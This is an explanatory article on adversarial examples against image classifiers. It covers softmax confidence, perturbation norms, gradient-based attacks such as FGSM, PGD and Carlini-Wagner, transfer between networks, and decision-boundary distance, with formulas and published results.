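# Adversarial examples in image classifiers and the problem of confident errors

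## What is an adversarial example, and what does a classifier's confidence mean?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "cat", "dog" and "fox". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which perform many steps of arithmetic using numbers (the parameters) set by training on labelled pictures. An adversarial example is a picture that someone has deliberately altered so that the classifier mislabels it, although a person would still label it correctly. The alteration is often too faint to see. A classifier usually also outputs its confidence in the label, a number between 0 and 1, which can be very close to 1 even for an adversarial example.

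A confident error is a wrong label that a classifier assigns with high confidence. Adversarial examples are a well-known source of these errors, but classifiers also make them on ordinary photographs, and the two cases need separate treatment.

### From pixels to a label

The input to a classifier is a list of numbers. A grey picture has one brightness value per pixel and a colour picture has three, and researchers usually scale the values to run from 0 to 1. A colour picture 224 pixels on a side is therefore a list of 150,528 numbers, or a single point in a space with that many dimensions. The network turns this list into one raw score per class, the logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax formula then turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one:

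$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + \dots + e^{z_m}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of class $i$, $m$ is the number of classes and $e$ is about 2.718. The label is the class with the largest softmax value, and the confidence is that value.

Suppose a picture of a cat produces logits of 4 for "cat", 2 for "dog" and 1 for "fox". The exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 64.7, so the softmax values are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The label is "cat" with a confidence of 84%. If someone alters the picture so that the logits become 2.5, 4.5 and 1, the softmax values become 0.12, 0.86 and 0.03. The label is now "dog" with a confidence of 86%, slightly higher than the right answer had before. Because of the exponential, each extra point by which one logit leads another multiplies the ratio of their softmax values by 2.7, so modest changes in the logits can replace one confident answer with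 another.

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 84 out of 100 answers given with 84% confidence are right. The softmax formula doesn't guarantee calibration; only measurement can establish it. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the softmax output as "treated as a probability distribution". That wording is accurate, because the formula only compares the listed classes with each other. Given a picture of a bicycle, the classifier above still has to divide 100% among cat, dog and fox.

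In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) trained a small network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. It mislabelled only 1.69% of the test digits, but its average confidence on those mistakes was 86%. Still, a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 97% of the time. So on pictures like the training data, low confidence is a decent warning sign, even where the value is a bad estimate of the chance of being right.

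Somewhere between the cat picture and its altered version, the top class switches. The decision boundary is the set of all inputs where such a switch happens. Where "cat" and "dog" meet, their logits are equal, so neither can have a softmax value above one half, and confidence is low very close to the boundary. High confidence means that the logits are far apart, but the picture may still be a small pixel distance from the boundary, because a small change in the pixels may move the logits a long way.

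### A change within a budget

To state the definition exactly, let $x$ be a picture that the classifier $C$ labels correctly as $y$, and let $\delta$ be the perturbation, the change that an attacker adds to it. Then $x + \delta$ is an adversarial example if

$$C(x+\delta) \neq y, \qquad \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon, \qquad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n$$

The last condition only keeps all $n$ pixel values in the legal range. The norm $\|\delta\|$ measures the size of the whole perturbation as a single number, and the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) is the largest size allowed.

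Most papers use one of two norms. The maximum-change norm, $L_\infty$, is the largest change to any single pixel value, $\max_i |\delta_i|$. Under a limit of $\varepsilon$ on this norm, the attacker can change every pixel, but none by more than $\varepsilon$. The Euclidean norm, $L_2$, is the straight-line distance, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$. A limit on this norm restricts the total change, which the attacker can concentrate in a few pixels.

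Different norms can rank the same two changes differently. An ordinary 8-bit image file stores each value as one of 256 levels, so the smallest possible step is 1/255 on a scale from 0 to 1. Shifting all 150,528 values of the colour picture by one step gives a maximum change of about 0.004 and a Euclidean length of about 1.5. Changing a single value from 0 to 1 gives 1 on both measures, which makes it the larger change by maximum change but the smaller by Euclidean length. A robustness figure therefore means little without its norm and budget.

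The budget is a rough proxy for what people care about, which is whether a person would still give the picture the same label. Carlini and Wagner conceded that no such distance matches human perception perfectly. For example, shifting a whole photograph sideways by one pixel can produce a large perturbation in either norm, though hardly anyone would notice. For very small budgets, however, the proxy is hard to dispute. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), which showed a panda misclassified as a "gibbon", argued that a classifier has no good reason to respond to changes smaller than the precision of the image file. Carlini and Wagner later got Inception v3, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, to mislabel images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

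An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label. A targeted attack is harder because the classifier has to give a specific wrong label that the attacker chose beforehand.

Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the system. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current terminology of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines a white-box attack as one made with full knowledge of the system, including its parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker can typically only submit pictures and see the output, which is sometimes the confidence values and sometimes just the label. This is less limiting than it sounds, because recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker can also build a substitute model, attack that, and rely on transfer, the tendency of an adversarial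 example made for one model to fool another. Even a black-box attacker always knows something about the system. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) points out that anyone attacking an image classifier already knows that its inputs are pixels and roughly what sort of pictures it was trained on.

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly after the strongest attack anyone has tried within the budget. If a classifier labels 95 of 100 test images correctly and the strongest attack makes it mislabel 60 of those, its clean accuracy is 95% and its robust accuracy is 35%.

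A classifier's measured accuracy under attack depends on which attacks were tried, and a better attack can only lower it. Defensive distillation, a training method from the mid-2010s, had cut the success rate of the attacks then in use from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then wrote stronger attacks that succeeded against it on 100% of images, so the low success rate had reflected the weakness of the earlier attacks.

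### The discovery

Attacks on classifiers predate the deep networks that made them famous. Biggio and Roli date the field to 2004, when researchers showed that a spammer could evade a linear spam filter by changing a few well-chosen words while keeping the message readable. Such a filter adds up a weight for each word. Some researchers hoped for a while that nonlinear classifiers would resist attack. In 2013 two groups independently found a way to attack them by following the gradient, which gives the rate at which the classifier's output changes as each input value changes.

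One group, Biggio, Corona and colleagues, came from computer security. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first published in 2013), they attacked detectors of malicious PDF files that worked by counting keywords in a file's structure. Removing content tends to break a PDF, so the attack only added keywords. It started from a malicious file and moved step by step in the direction that most lowered the detector's score for "malicious", up to a maximum distance from the original. Against a linear classifier, five to ten added keywords were almost always enough. Neural networks were harder to evade at first, because their output was nearly flat far from the boundary and the gradient gave little guidance. That changed when the researchers added a term that pulled the search towards files resembling harmless ones. An attacker without access to the detector did almost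 as well by training a substitute on 100 files. In a small image experiment, the attack also altered a handwritten 3 until a linear classifier labelled it as a 7.

The other group wanted to understand what deep networks learn. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) looked for the smallest Euclidean change to a picture that would make a network give it a label they had chosen. According to Biggio and Roli, they had expected a visible change, such as a different background or a change in the object's structure. Finding the exact minimum is too hard when the classifier is a neural network, so they used a standard optimisation routine to minimise a weighted sum of the size of the change and the network's loss (its error measured against the chosen label). They searched for the weighting that gave the smallest successful change.

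Szegedy and colleagues found that small changes could make a network misclassify every picture they tried. This worked on networks for handwritten digits, photographs and frames from YouTube videos. Their best-known figure shows unrelated pictures that a photograph classifier labels "ostrich" after nearly invisible changes. The average change over 64 such pictures was 0.0065 per pixel value (as a root mean square), less than two of the 256 brightness levels. They named the altered pictures "adversarial examples".

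When random noise with a standard deviation of 1 on the 0-to-1 scale made the digits hardly readable, the network still labelled 51% of them correctly. It labelled none correctly after perturbations of about 0.06 made for that particular network. The direction of the change fools the network, and random noise almost never points in that direction.

Szegedy and colleagues also found that adversarial examples made for one network can fool another, though the effect was weaker than people sometimes claim. They trained two networks of the same design on separate halves of the digit data. Minimal adversarial examples made for one network produced a 5.9% error rate on the other, against 2.4% for random noise of similar size. Enlarging the perturbations to 0.1 raised the error rate to 43%, against 2.8% for noise. The examples therefore transferred mostly when the perturbations were larger than needed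 to fool the original network.

The two groups had posed different problems, and the difference affects how confident the resulting errors are. The closest misclassified image lies just across the decision boundary, where the top two classes nearly tie, so a truly minimal adversarial example is not a very confident error. Biggio, Corona and colleagues did not want such an example, because a defender could undo it by slightly adjusting the detector's threshold. They looked for the most confident error available within a limit on how much the input could change. Biggio and Roli later listed the belief that adversarial examples should be minimal as the main misconception about them. Minimal changes are useful for studying how sensitive a network is, but a real attacker would change the input as much as the limit allowed.

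### Confident errors without an attacker

A classifier can also be confidently wrong about an image that nobody has altered. This can happen when the object belongs to one of the classifier's classes, but the light, weather or camera differs from the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a model trained on daytime images and used at night. Such images still have a correct label, just as a cat photographed in fog should still be classified as a cat.

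When a picture belongs to none of the classes, no label is right, so the best possible result is low confidence or no answer. Softmax confidence is not reliably low for such pictures. Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit classifier had an average confidence of 91% on random noise and 92% on pictures of printed letters.

Both are cases of distribution shift, a difference between the images a model is used on and those it was trained on. A change in conditions is usually called covariate shift, and the appearance of new classes is usually called semantic shift. Broadly, an out-of-distribution image is any image unlike the training data, but usage varies. *COOkeD* (2025), a paper on detecting such images, reserves the term for new classes and counts the foggy cat as in-distribution because the classifier should be able to handle it.

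Researchers also disagree about how to categorize adversarial examples. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) lists them under covariate shift, along with changes in background and sensor. *TASTE* (2026) tests a detector on adversarial examples, new classes and 19 everyday corruptions such as fog, blur and snow, and treats adversarial examples as a separate worst case.

It seems right to separate robust accuracy from accuracy on ordinary images, because an adversarial example is the outcome of a search. One of the digit networks that Szegedy and colleagues attacked had an error rate of 1.64% on ordinary test digits, yet they could still find a misclassified image very close to every digit they tried. Robust accuracy measures what an opponent could achieve within a budget, not how often a classifier errs on the images it ordinarily receives. A good score under attack also doesn't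 show how well the classifier will work at night, since nightfall changes the pixels by far more than a budget of a few brightness levels.

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) used evolutionary algorithms and gradient methods to produce pictures that look to a person like static or abstract patterns, but that networks labelled as familiar objects with 99.99% confidence. Like adversarial examples, these pictures were found by a deliberate search. But they never had a correct label that a person could still see, so they don't meet the definition and belong with the pictures of no known class.

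## How was the panda turned into a gibbon?

The best-known adversarial example started as a photograph of a giant panda. Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy, then at Google, published it in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They used GoogLeNet, a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. GoogLeNet labelled the photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After the researchers added a faint pattern, GoogLeNet labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, although the two pictures look the same to a person.

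The perturbation could change any one value by at most .007, which is one brightness level of an 8-bit file on the number scale that GoogLeNet uses internally. The pattern on its own looks like coloured static, and GoogLeNet labelled it "nematode", a kind of worm, with only 8.2% confidence. So the pattern had its effect only in combination with the photograph, and wasn't a hidden picture of a gibbon.

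### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy computed the pattern with a procedure they named the fast gradient sign method. It begins with the network's loss. For a softmax classifier this is usually the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the softmax value of the correct class:

$$J(x, y) = -\ln p_y$$

The loss on the original panda image was −ln 0.577, or about 0.55. After the attack, the classifier gave "panda" a probability of at most 0.7%, so the loss was at least 4.96.

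The next step is to find out how the loss depends on each pixel value. Training uses an algorithm called backpropagation to calculate how the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly, then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss. The attacker leaves the parameters alone and uses backpropagation to calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. This gradient has one number per pixel value, positive where raising the value would raise the loss and negative where lowering it would.

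The attacker then discards the sizes of these numbers and keeps only their signs, multiplies the signs by ε, and adds the result to the picture:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x, y)\big)$$

Suppose a picture had just three values, with gradients of 0.5, −0.02 and 0.1. With ε = .007, the attack raises the first value by .007, lowers the second by .007 and raises the third by .007. If the gradient stays the same over the step, the loss goes up by .007 × (0.5 + 0.02 + 0.1), or about .0043. The second value contributes very little, but there is no reason to change it by less than the full amount, because this budget limits each value separately. (With a Euclidean budget the values would compete for a shared allowance, and the best step would be proportional to the gradient itself.)

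The attack only makes "panda" less likely, without specifying "gibbon" or any other replacement. The network's parameters determine the new class, which is often closely related to the old one. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, complained that untargeted attacks on ImageNet can produce uninteresting errors, such as mistaking one breed of sled dog for another. An attacker who wants a particular label can compute the loss for that label and change the image in the direction that lowers it.

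### From one picture to an error rate

The panda example shows that a network can switch from a correct label to a very confident wrong one when no pixel value changes by more than one brightness level. But a single image can't show how often this happens or how confident the errors usually are. GoogLeNet's confidence in the original panda label was not very high, which may have made the switch easier. GoogLeNet was also just one network from 2014 with no special protection, so the result doesn't show how a different or newer classifier would do under the same attack.

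Two years later, in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) measured the error rate of a later network, Inception v3, on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which are not used in training. A normally trained Inception v3 mislabels about 22% of these images when they are unaltered. The fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step, raised the error rate to between 63% and 69% for budgets of 2 to 32 brightness levels. About a third of the images still got the right label, and increasing the budget within this range made little difference.

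The 2014 paper reported its own error rates for smaller images. MNIST is the collection of handwritten digits from the previous section, and CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Each unit in a maxout network outputs the largest of several weighted sums.

| Images | Classifier | Budget (maximum change) | Error rate under attack | Average confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
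| MNIST | softmax classifier with no hidden layers | .25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| MNIST | maxout network | .25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | convolutional maxout network | .1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

The budget of .25 on the MNIST digits is a quarter of the way from black to white, or about 64 brightness levels, and anyone can see a change that large. Goodfellow and colleagues defended this choice by arguing that each MNIST pixel is essentially either ink or no ink, so people can still read the altered digits easily. That seems fair, and the altered digits do count as adversarial examples, but unlike the panda, they aren't evidence about invisible changes. The CIFAR-10 budget is harder to picture because the researchers had rescaled the images first. It was about a fifth of the standard deviation of the rescaled values.

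On the digits, the maxout network made fewer mistakes than the simple classifier but was much more confident in them.

### Why tiny changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they behave too much like linear functions. When a linear function has many inputs, small changes to each can add up to a large change in the output. Before 2014, the usual guess was nearly the opposite, that adversarial examples came from the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. Szegedy and colleagues had suggested that they might be like the rational numbers among the real numbers, extremely improbable yet close to practically every image.

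Take a score that is a weighted sum of the $d$ values in a picture, $w \cdot x$. A perturbation $\delta$ changes the score by $w \cdot \delta$. If the attacker changes every value by ε in the direction of the sign of its weight, all the small contributions add up. With $m$ as the average size of a weight, the total is

$$\varepsilon \, m \, d$$

If the signs are random instead, the contributions mostly cancel, and the typical total is only about

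$$\varepsilon \, m \sqrt{d}$$

The maximum change is the same in both cases, and so is the Euclidean length. Only the pattern of signs differs.

A toy model shows how large the gap can be. Suppose the log-odds of "gibbon" over "panda", the difference between their two logits, is a weighted sum of the 150,528 values in a colour picture 224 pixels on a side. Let $m$ be 0.01 and ε be 0.007. The aligned change then shifts the log-odds by about 10.5, while a random change shifts them by about 0.027. If the log-odds start at −5 and these are the only two classes, "gibbon" starts with a probability of 0.7%. The aligned change raises the log-odds to 5.5 and the probability to about 99.6%, while the random change leaves the probability at about 0.7%.

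GoogLeNet is not a weighted sum, and the values of $m$ and the starting log-odds are made up for illustration. The published confidences still give a lower bound on the real shift. "Gibbon" had at most 42.3% before the attack and "panda" at most 0.7% after it, so the gap between their logits moved by at least 5.3.

The result depends heavily on the choice of $m$. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* treats the average weight as fixed while the number of inputs grows, but networks with more inputs normally have smaller weights. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) analyzes one unit connected to every pixel. With weights of the usual size, the effect of an aligned change grows like the square root of $d$ rather than $d$. In the toy model, weights of size $1/\sqrt{d}$ would make $m$ about 0.0026 and the aligned shift about 2.7, which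 is too small to turn the panda into a gibbon. An aligned change has about 388 times the effect of a random one with either choice of $m$, which makes this ratio the more solid part of the argument.

Experiments support the broad prediction that classifiers with more input dimensions are more vulnerable. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) tested several network designs on image collections of widely varying dimension. Adversarial examples consistently became easier to construct as the dimension rose. The experiments did not establish whether the cause is the geometry of high-dimensional data or the design of the networks.

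The linear argument also explains why training with random noise does little to protect a network. Goodfellow and colleagues trained maxout networks on digits with noise as large as the changes the attack could make. Without noise, the error rate under attack was 89.4%. When the noise randomly raised or lowered each pixel by the full ε, the error rate was 86.2%, with 97.3% average confidence. When they drew each pixel's change uniformly from between −ε and ε, it was 90.4%, with 97.8% confidence. The effects of random changes mostly cancel, so the networks were rarely trained on changes that would fool them. Training on adversarial examples helped much more.

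The argument is exact for a truly linear classifier. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell 3s from 7s, and the attack raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. They pointed out that designers of deep networks choose components that behave almost linearly, because such networks are easier to train.

Carlini and Wagner later found some support for this. They moved in a straight line from an image to its adversarial version and recorded the logit of the wrong class along the way. For 1,000 test images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, the logit rose almost in proportion to the distance, with a correlation above .9.

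*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) went further, concluding that the linear explanation's basic assumption is false. Many common networks are piecewise linear, meaning that the input space divides into regions and the network is exactly linear within each one. If the linear explanation were strictly right, an image and its adversarial version would lie in the same region. The paper found that they didn't, and that the path between them crossed significantly more regions than a path in a random direction.

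The two findings are compatible because a path can cross many regions and still rise fairly steadily if the slope changes only a little at each crossing. So the strict version of the linear account is wrong, but a looser version still holds, in which the gradient at the original image is a useful guide to what happens a short distance away. The guide seems to be imperfect, since Inception v3 still classified some images correctly after a single step.

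### Better attacks: more steps or smaller changes

The obvious improvement is to recompute the gradient along the way. In both of their 2016 papers, Kurakin and colleagues changed each pixel value by one brightness level at a time and took a new gradient after every step. They clipped back any value that had moved further from the original than the budget allowed. They also ran a targeted version that pushed each image toward the class to which the network gave the lowest probability, such as airplane for a picture of a dog. This version made Inception v3 mislabel more than 99% of images.

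Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treated the attack as a standard optimisation problem: find the highest loss within the budget. Their method, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeats the step

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \,\text{sign}(\nabla_x J(x^t, y))\big)$$

where $\alpha$ is the size of one step and $\Pi$ moves the result to the nearest point within the budget. With a maximum-change budget, that just means clipping each value. The search starts from a random point within the budget rather than from the original image, and the attacker can run it several times from different points. (The name says "descent" because raising the loss is the same as lowering its negative.)

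A search like this could easily get stuck at a mediocre answer. To check, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points for each of several test images. The runs ended at many points that were far apart, but the final losses were nearly the same, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack that relies only on gradients would do much better than PGD, but acknowledged that their experiments couldn't rule out rare, isolated points with a much higher loss.

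PGD has since become the standard test of robustness, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025). In a typical setup, *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) runs PGD from three random starting points, taking 20 steps from each, with each step a quarter of the budget. An image counts as a failure if any of the three runs fools the network.

Testing a classifier with only a one-step attack can greatly overstate its robustness. Kurakin and colleagues trained an Inception v3 network on one-step adversarial examples. At a budget of eight brightness levels, the network labelled 74.5% of images correctly under a one-step attack and 3.0% under the repeated, targeted attack.

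Carlini and Wagner approached the problem from the other side. PGD fixes the budget and looks for the highest loss. Their attack fixes the wrong label and looks for the smallest change that produces it. In its Euclidean version, it minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} z_i(x') - z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\Big)$$

Here $t$ is the label the attacker wants, $z_i(x')$ is the logit of class $i$, and $c$ sets how much getting the wrong label matters relative to keeping the change small. The function $f$ measures how far the target's logit is below the highest other logit. Once the target leads by κ (kappa), $f$ stops falling, and the search can only reduce the size of the change. The attack repeats the search with different values of $c$ to find the smallest one that still works.

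When κ is zero, the attack stops just past the decision boundary, where the classifier is wrong but not confident. A larger κ makes the error more confident but requires a larger change to the image. If κ is 5, the target's softmax value is at least 148 times that of any other class. If only one other class has a non-negligible probability, the classifier's confidence in the target is at least 99.3%, the same figure as for the gibbon.

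Carlini and Wagner used logits because a confident network's softmax output hardly changes with the pixels, so its gradient is close to zero and gives a search little guidance. For one objective based on softmax values, the average gradient was about one millionth at the original image and one half at the nearest adversarial example, so no single value of $c$ could suit both the start and the end of the search.

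They compared the attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images that Inception v3 had labelled correctly. When any wrong label would do and they could choose the step size for each image, a single gradient-sign step always succeeded. But when they picked the wrong label at random beforehand, the single step succeeded for only 2% of images, compared with 99% for the repeated step and 100% for their own attack.

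### Fooling a network the attacker has never seen

All of these attacks need the network's gradient, and therefore its parameters, unless the attacker can use examples made for another classifier that also fool the network. Szegedy and colleagues tested this kind of transfer between networks trained on separate halves of the digit data and between different types of classifier. Examples made for a network with two hidden layers fooled a linear classifier on 28.9% of images, compared with 5.0% for larger random noise, but examples made for the linear classifier fooled the network on only 2%.

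The linear account may also explain why adversarial examples made for one network can fool another. Goodfellow and colleagues moved an image of a digit further and further in the direction given by the signs of the gradient, and the network kept mislabeling it over a wide range of distances. The adversarial examples therefore filled a broad region, and another network with roughly similar weights would probably get much of that region wrong too. If they had filled only tiny isolated pockets, two separately trained networks would be unlikely to share them. The researchers proposed that networks trained on the same task all resemble the linear classifier that one would get from the same data, and so tend to make the same mistakes.

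"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" tested whether different classifiers make the same mistakes, using adversarial digits made for a deep maxout network. On the digits that the maxout network got wrong, a softmax classifier with no hidden layers chose the same wrong label 54.6% of the time. When both got a digit wrong, they chose the same label 84.6% of the time.

That is a lot of agreement for nine possible wrong labels, but some of it would occur without any shared linearity, because a distorted 4 probably resembles a 9 more than a 0 to almost any classifier. The researchers also tested a radial basis function network, which responds strongly only to inputs near a stored reference point and is much less linear. It chose the maxout network's wrong label 16.0% of the time, or 54.3% of the time when both were wrong. The difference between 54.3% and 84.6% is better evidence for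 the linear account than the 84.6% alone. Goodfellow and colleagues claimed only that linear behaviour is a major cause of transfer, and accepted that it doesn't explain every shared mistake.

Averaging several networks in the hope that their individual quirks cancel out also fails, because the networks share mistakes. Goodfellow and colleagues trained twelve maxout networks on the digits from different random starting points and combined them. An attack on the whole group produced an error rate of 91.1%. When they designed the attack against only one member, the group's error rate was still 87.9%.

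Transfer was weaker between ImageNet networks. Kurakin and colleagues trained two copies of Inception v3 from different random starting points and attacked each by changing pixel values by at most 16 brightness levels. Of the one-step examples that fooled one copy, 56% to 58% also fooled the other. The rate was 41% to 46% for the repeated untargeted attack and only 13% to 15% for the repeated attack aimed at the least likely class. The second copy might have got some of those last images wrong anyway. The attack that worked best on its own network transferred worst. The researchers suggested that repeated steps fit the perturbation too closely to one network's parameters, but they didn't test this.

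*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) warns that a change of 16 levels can damage the content of a picture, so that many networks fail on it without sharing a weakness. This concern applies even more to the digits, whose budget is about 64 levels. The paper also found that attacks can transfer poorly between two networks of the same design if only one was trained to resist attacks.

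Transfer also depends on the source network. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that adversarial examples transferred better when the source network had itself been adversarially trained. This held for convolutional networks, for vision transformers (a newer design), and for transfer between the two. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) used 240,000 altered images to study transfer between classifiers that detect AI-generated pictures. Tests using a single source network, or the average over several, could substantially understate a detector's vulnerability, because a real attacker can try several source networks and needs only one to work.

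## How close to an ordinary image does a wrong answer lie?

A successful attack shows that some change within the perturbation budget produces a wrong label, but not how small such a change can be. Researchers therefore estimate the boundary distance, the size of the smallest change that moves an image across the decision boundary. Like the budget, this distance depends on the norm used to measure the change. A decision boundary is brittle if the distance is tiny for most of the images the classifier receives.

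Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, give a formal version of this idea for classifiers with two classes. Their "boundary susceptibility probability" is the chance that a randomly drawn input $x$ has a differently labelled input within a radius $r$:

$$B_r(f) = P\{\text{some } x' \text{ with } \|x'-x\|_2 \le r \text{ has } f(x') \neq f(x)\}$$

This formula doesn't include the correct labels. A useless classifier that labels everything "panda" scores zero because its answer never changes, while a classifier that is right about nearly every image can still score close to 1. Zhang and colleagues proved that a classifier's excess error under the worst attack is at least half the sum of its ordinary excess error and $B_r$, and at most the whole sum. Both excesses are measured from the lowest error rate that any classifier could reach with no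 attacker. So brittleness adds to the error under attack separately from ordinary mistakes.

### The distance to a flat boundary

For a linear classifier, the boundary distance has an exact formula. Let $s(x) = w \cdot x + b$ be the log-odds of "gibbon" over "panda", so that the boundary is where $s(x) = 0$. As in the previous section, moving every value by ε in the direction that helps the attacker shifts the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. The picture reaches the boundary when this shift equals the size of the original score, so

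$$\text{distance}_\infty = \frac{|s(x)|}{|w_1| + \dots + |w_d|}, \qquad \text{distance}_2 = \frac{|s(x)|}{\sqrt{w_1^2 + \dots + w_d^2}}$$

The second formula is for Euclidean length, where the most efficient change is along $w$. In both formulas, the denominator is the dual norm of the weights, which is the largest shift in the score that a perturbation of size 1 can cause.

The toy panda example from the previous section used 150,528 weights with an average size of 0.01, which add up to about 1,505, and the log-odds started at −5. The image's distance to the boundary is therefore 5 / 1,505, or about 0.0033, which is less than half of the attack's budget of 0.007. The rest of the budget makes the classifier confident in its wrong answer.

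Confidence depends only on the score, but an image's distance from the boundary also depends on the weights. Doubling all the weights and $b$ would raise the toy classifier's confidence in "panda" from 99.3% to 99.995% without moving the boundary.

### Estimating the distance for real networks

A neural network has no such formula, because its gradient changes from one point to the next. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) instead applies the linear formula repeatedly. Its algorithm starts at the image and, for every other class, computes the gap between that class's logit and the current label's, along with the gap's gradient. Dividing the gap by the length of its gradient would give the distance to that class's boundary if the boundary were flat. The algorithm moves the image to the nearest of these imaginary flat boundaries, computes new gradients there, and repeats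 until the label changes. It then lengthens the whole perturbation by 2% to make sure the image has crossed the boundary.

The table gives the average Euclidean length of the perturbations as a percentage of the image's length. For comparison, the last column gives the same figure for the one-step gradient-sign attack, run with the smallest budget that made the network mislabel 90% of the images.

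| Network | Images | Error rate without attack | DeepFool | One gradient-sign step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LeNet | MNIST digits | 1% | 20% | 100% |
| Network In Network | CIFAR-10 | 11.5% | 2.3% | 12% |
| CaffeNet | ImageNet | 42.6% | 0.27% | 3.5% |
| GoogLeNet | ImageNet | 31.3% | 0.19% | 4.7% |

For GoogLeNet, the network that misclassified the panda as a gibbon, a perturbation about one five-hundredth the Euclidean length of a typical photograph was enough to change the photograph's label. The gradient-sign method needed a perturbation about 25 times as long. Part of that difference comes from the choice of norm, because changing every pixel value by the same amount makes the perturbation longer than necessary in Euclidean terms.

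DeepFool chooses the step that looks best at each stage, so it can miss the nearest point where the classifier's answer changes, as its inventors acknowledged. Its figures are therefore upper limits on the true distances. The distances in the table are much shorter for the large ImageNet photographs than for the small digits, but the networks and tasks also differ, so we can't conclude from the table that the number of pixels is responsible.

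### Why random noise rarely crosses the boundary

In the toy panda, an aligned change had about 388 times the effect of a random one. If every weight has a size of exactly 0.01, the Euclidean distance from the picture to the boundary is about 1.3. The distance in a random direction is typically about 500, which would change each value by about 1.3 on average, more than the whole range from black to white.

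The factor of 388 is the square root of the number of dimensions, $d$, and this scaling isn't limited to linear classifiers. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that random noise must be on the order of $\sqrt{d}$ times as long as the smallest adversarial perturbation, provided that the boundaries between pairs of classes curve little enough near the image. They also found that an attacker who can only combine $m$ randomly chosen directions needs a perturbation about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times as long as the smallest one. For an attacker restricted to a random 1% of the dimensions, that is only about ten times as long, which may still be too faint to see in a large photograph.

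The researchers checked the second formula on four networks, one for digits, one for CIFAR-10 and two for ImageNet, using subspaces with as few as a hundredth of all dimensions. The measured perturbations were on average 1.00 to 1.10 times as long as predicted. To show how little freedom an attacker needs, they also built a perturbation entirely from faint copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016". It changed the label a network gave a photograph without visibly changing the photograph.

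So a classifier that copes well with noisy pictures may still be very brittle. The accuracy of the predictions also suggests that the boundaries are fairly flat, as the proof requires, though Fawzi and colleagues couldn't measure the curvature directly. They instead drew two-dimensional slices, in which the boundaries were nearly straight except where those of different classes met.

### How can a classifier with errors everywhere be accurate?

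The region of images that a classifier gets wrong can lie very close to nearly every photograph and still contain almost none of the images the classifier ordinarily receives. This is hard to imagine in three dimensions, so in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) built an artificial problem in which they could work out the geometry exactly.

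One study trained a classifier to decide which of two spheres a point was on. The spheres shared a centre in 500 dimensions and had radii of 1 and 1.3. After training on 50 million points, a network with two hidden layers made no errors on 20 million new ones, half from each sphere. The researchers then searched for errors with projected gradient descent, an attack that takes repeated steps, but moved the point back onto its own sphere after each step. Every error they found was therefore a legitimate data point with a clear correct label. From a typical point on the inner sphere, the nearest error they found was 0.18 away, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

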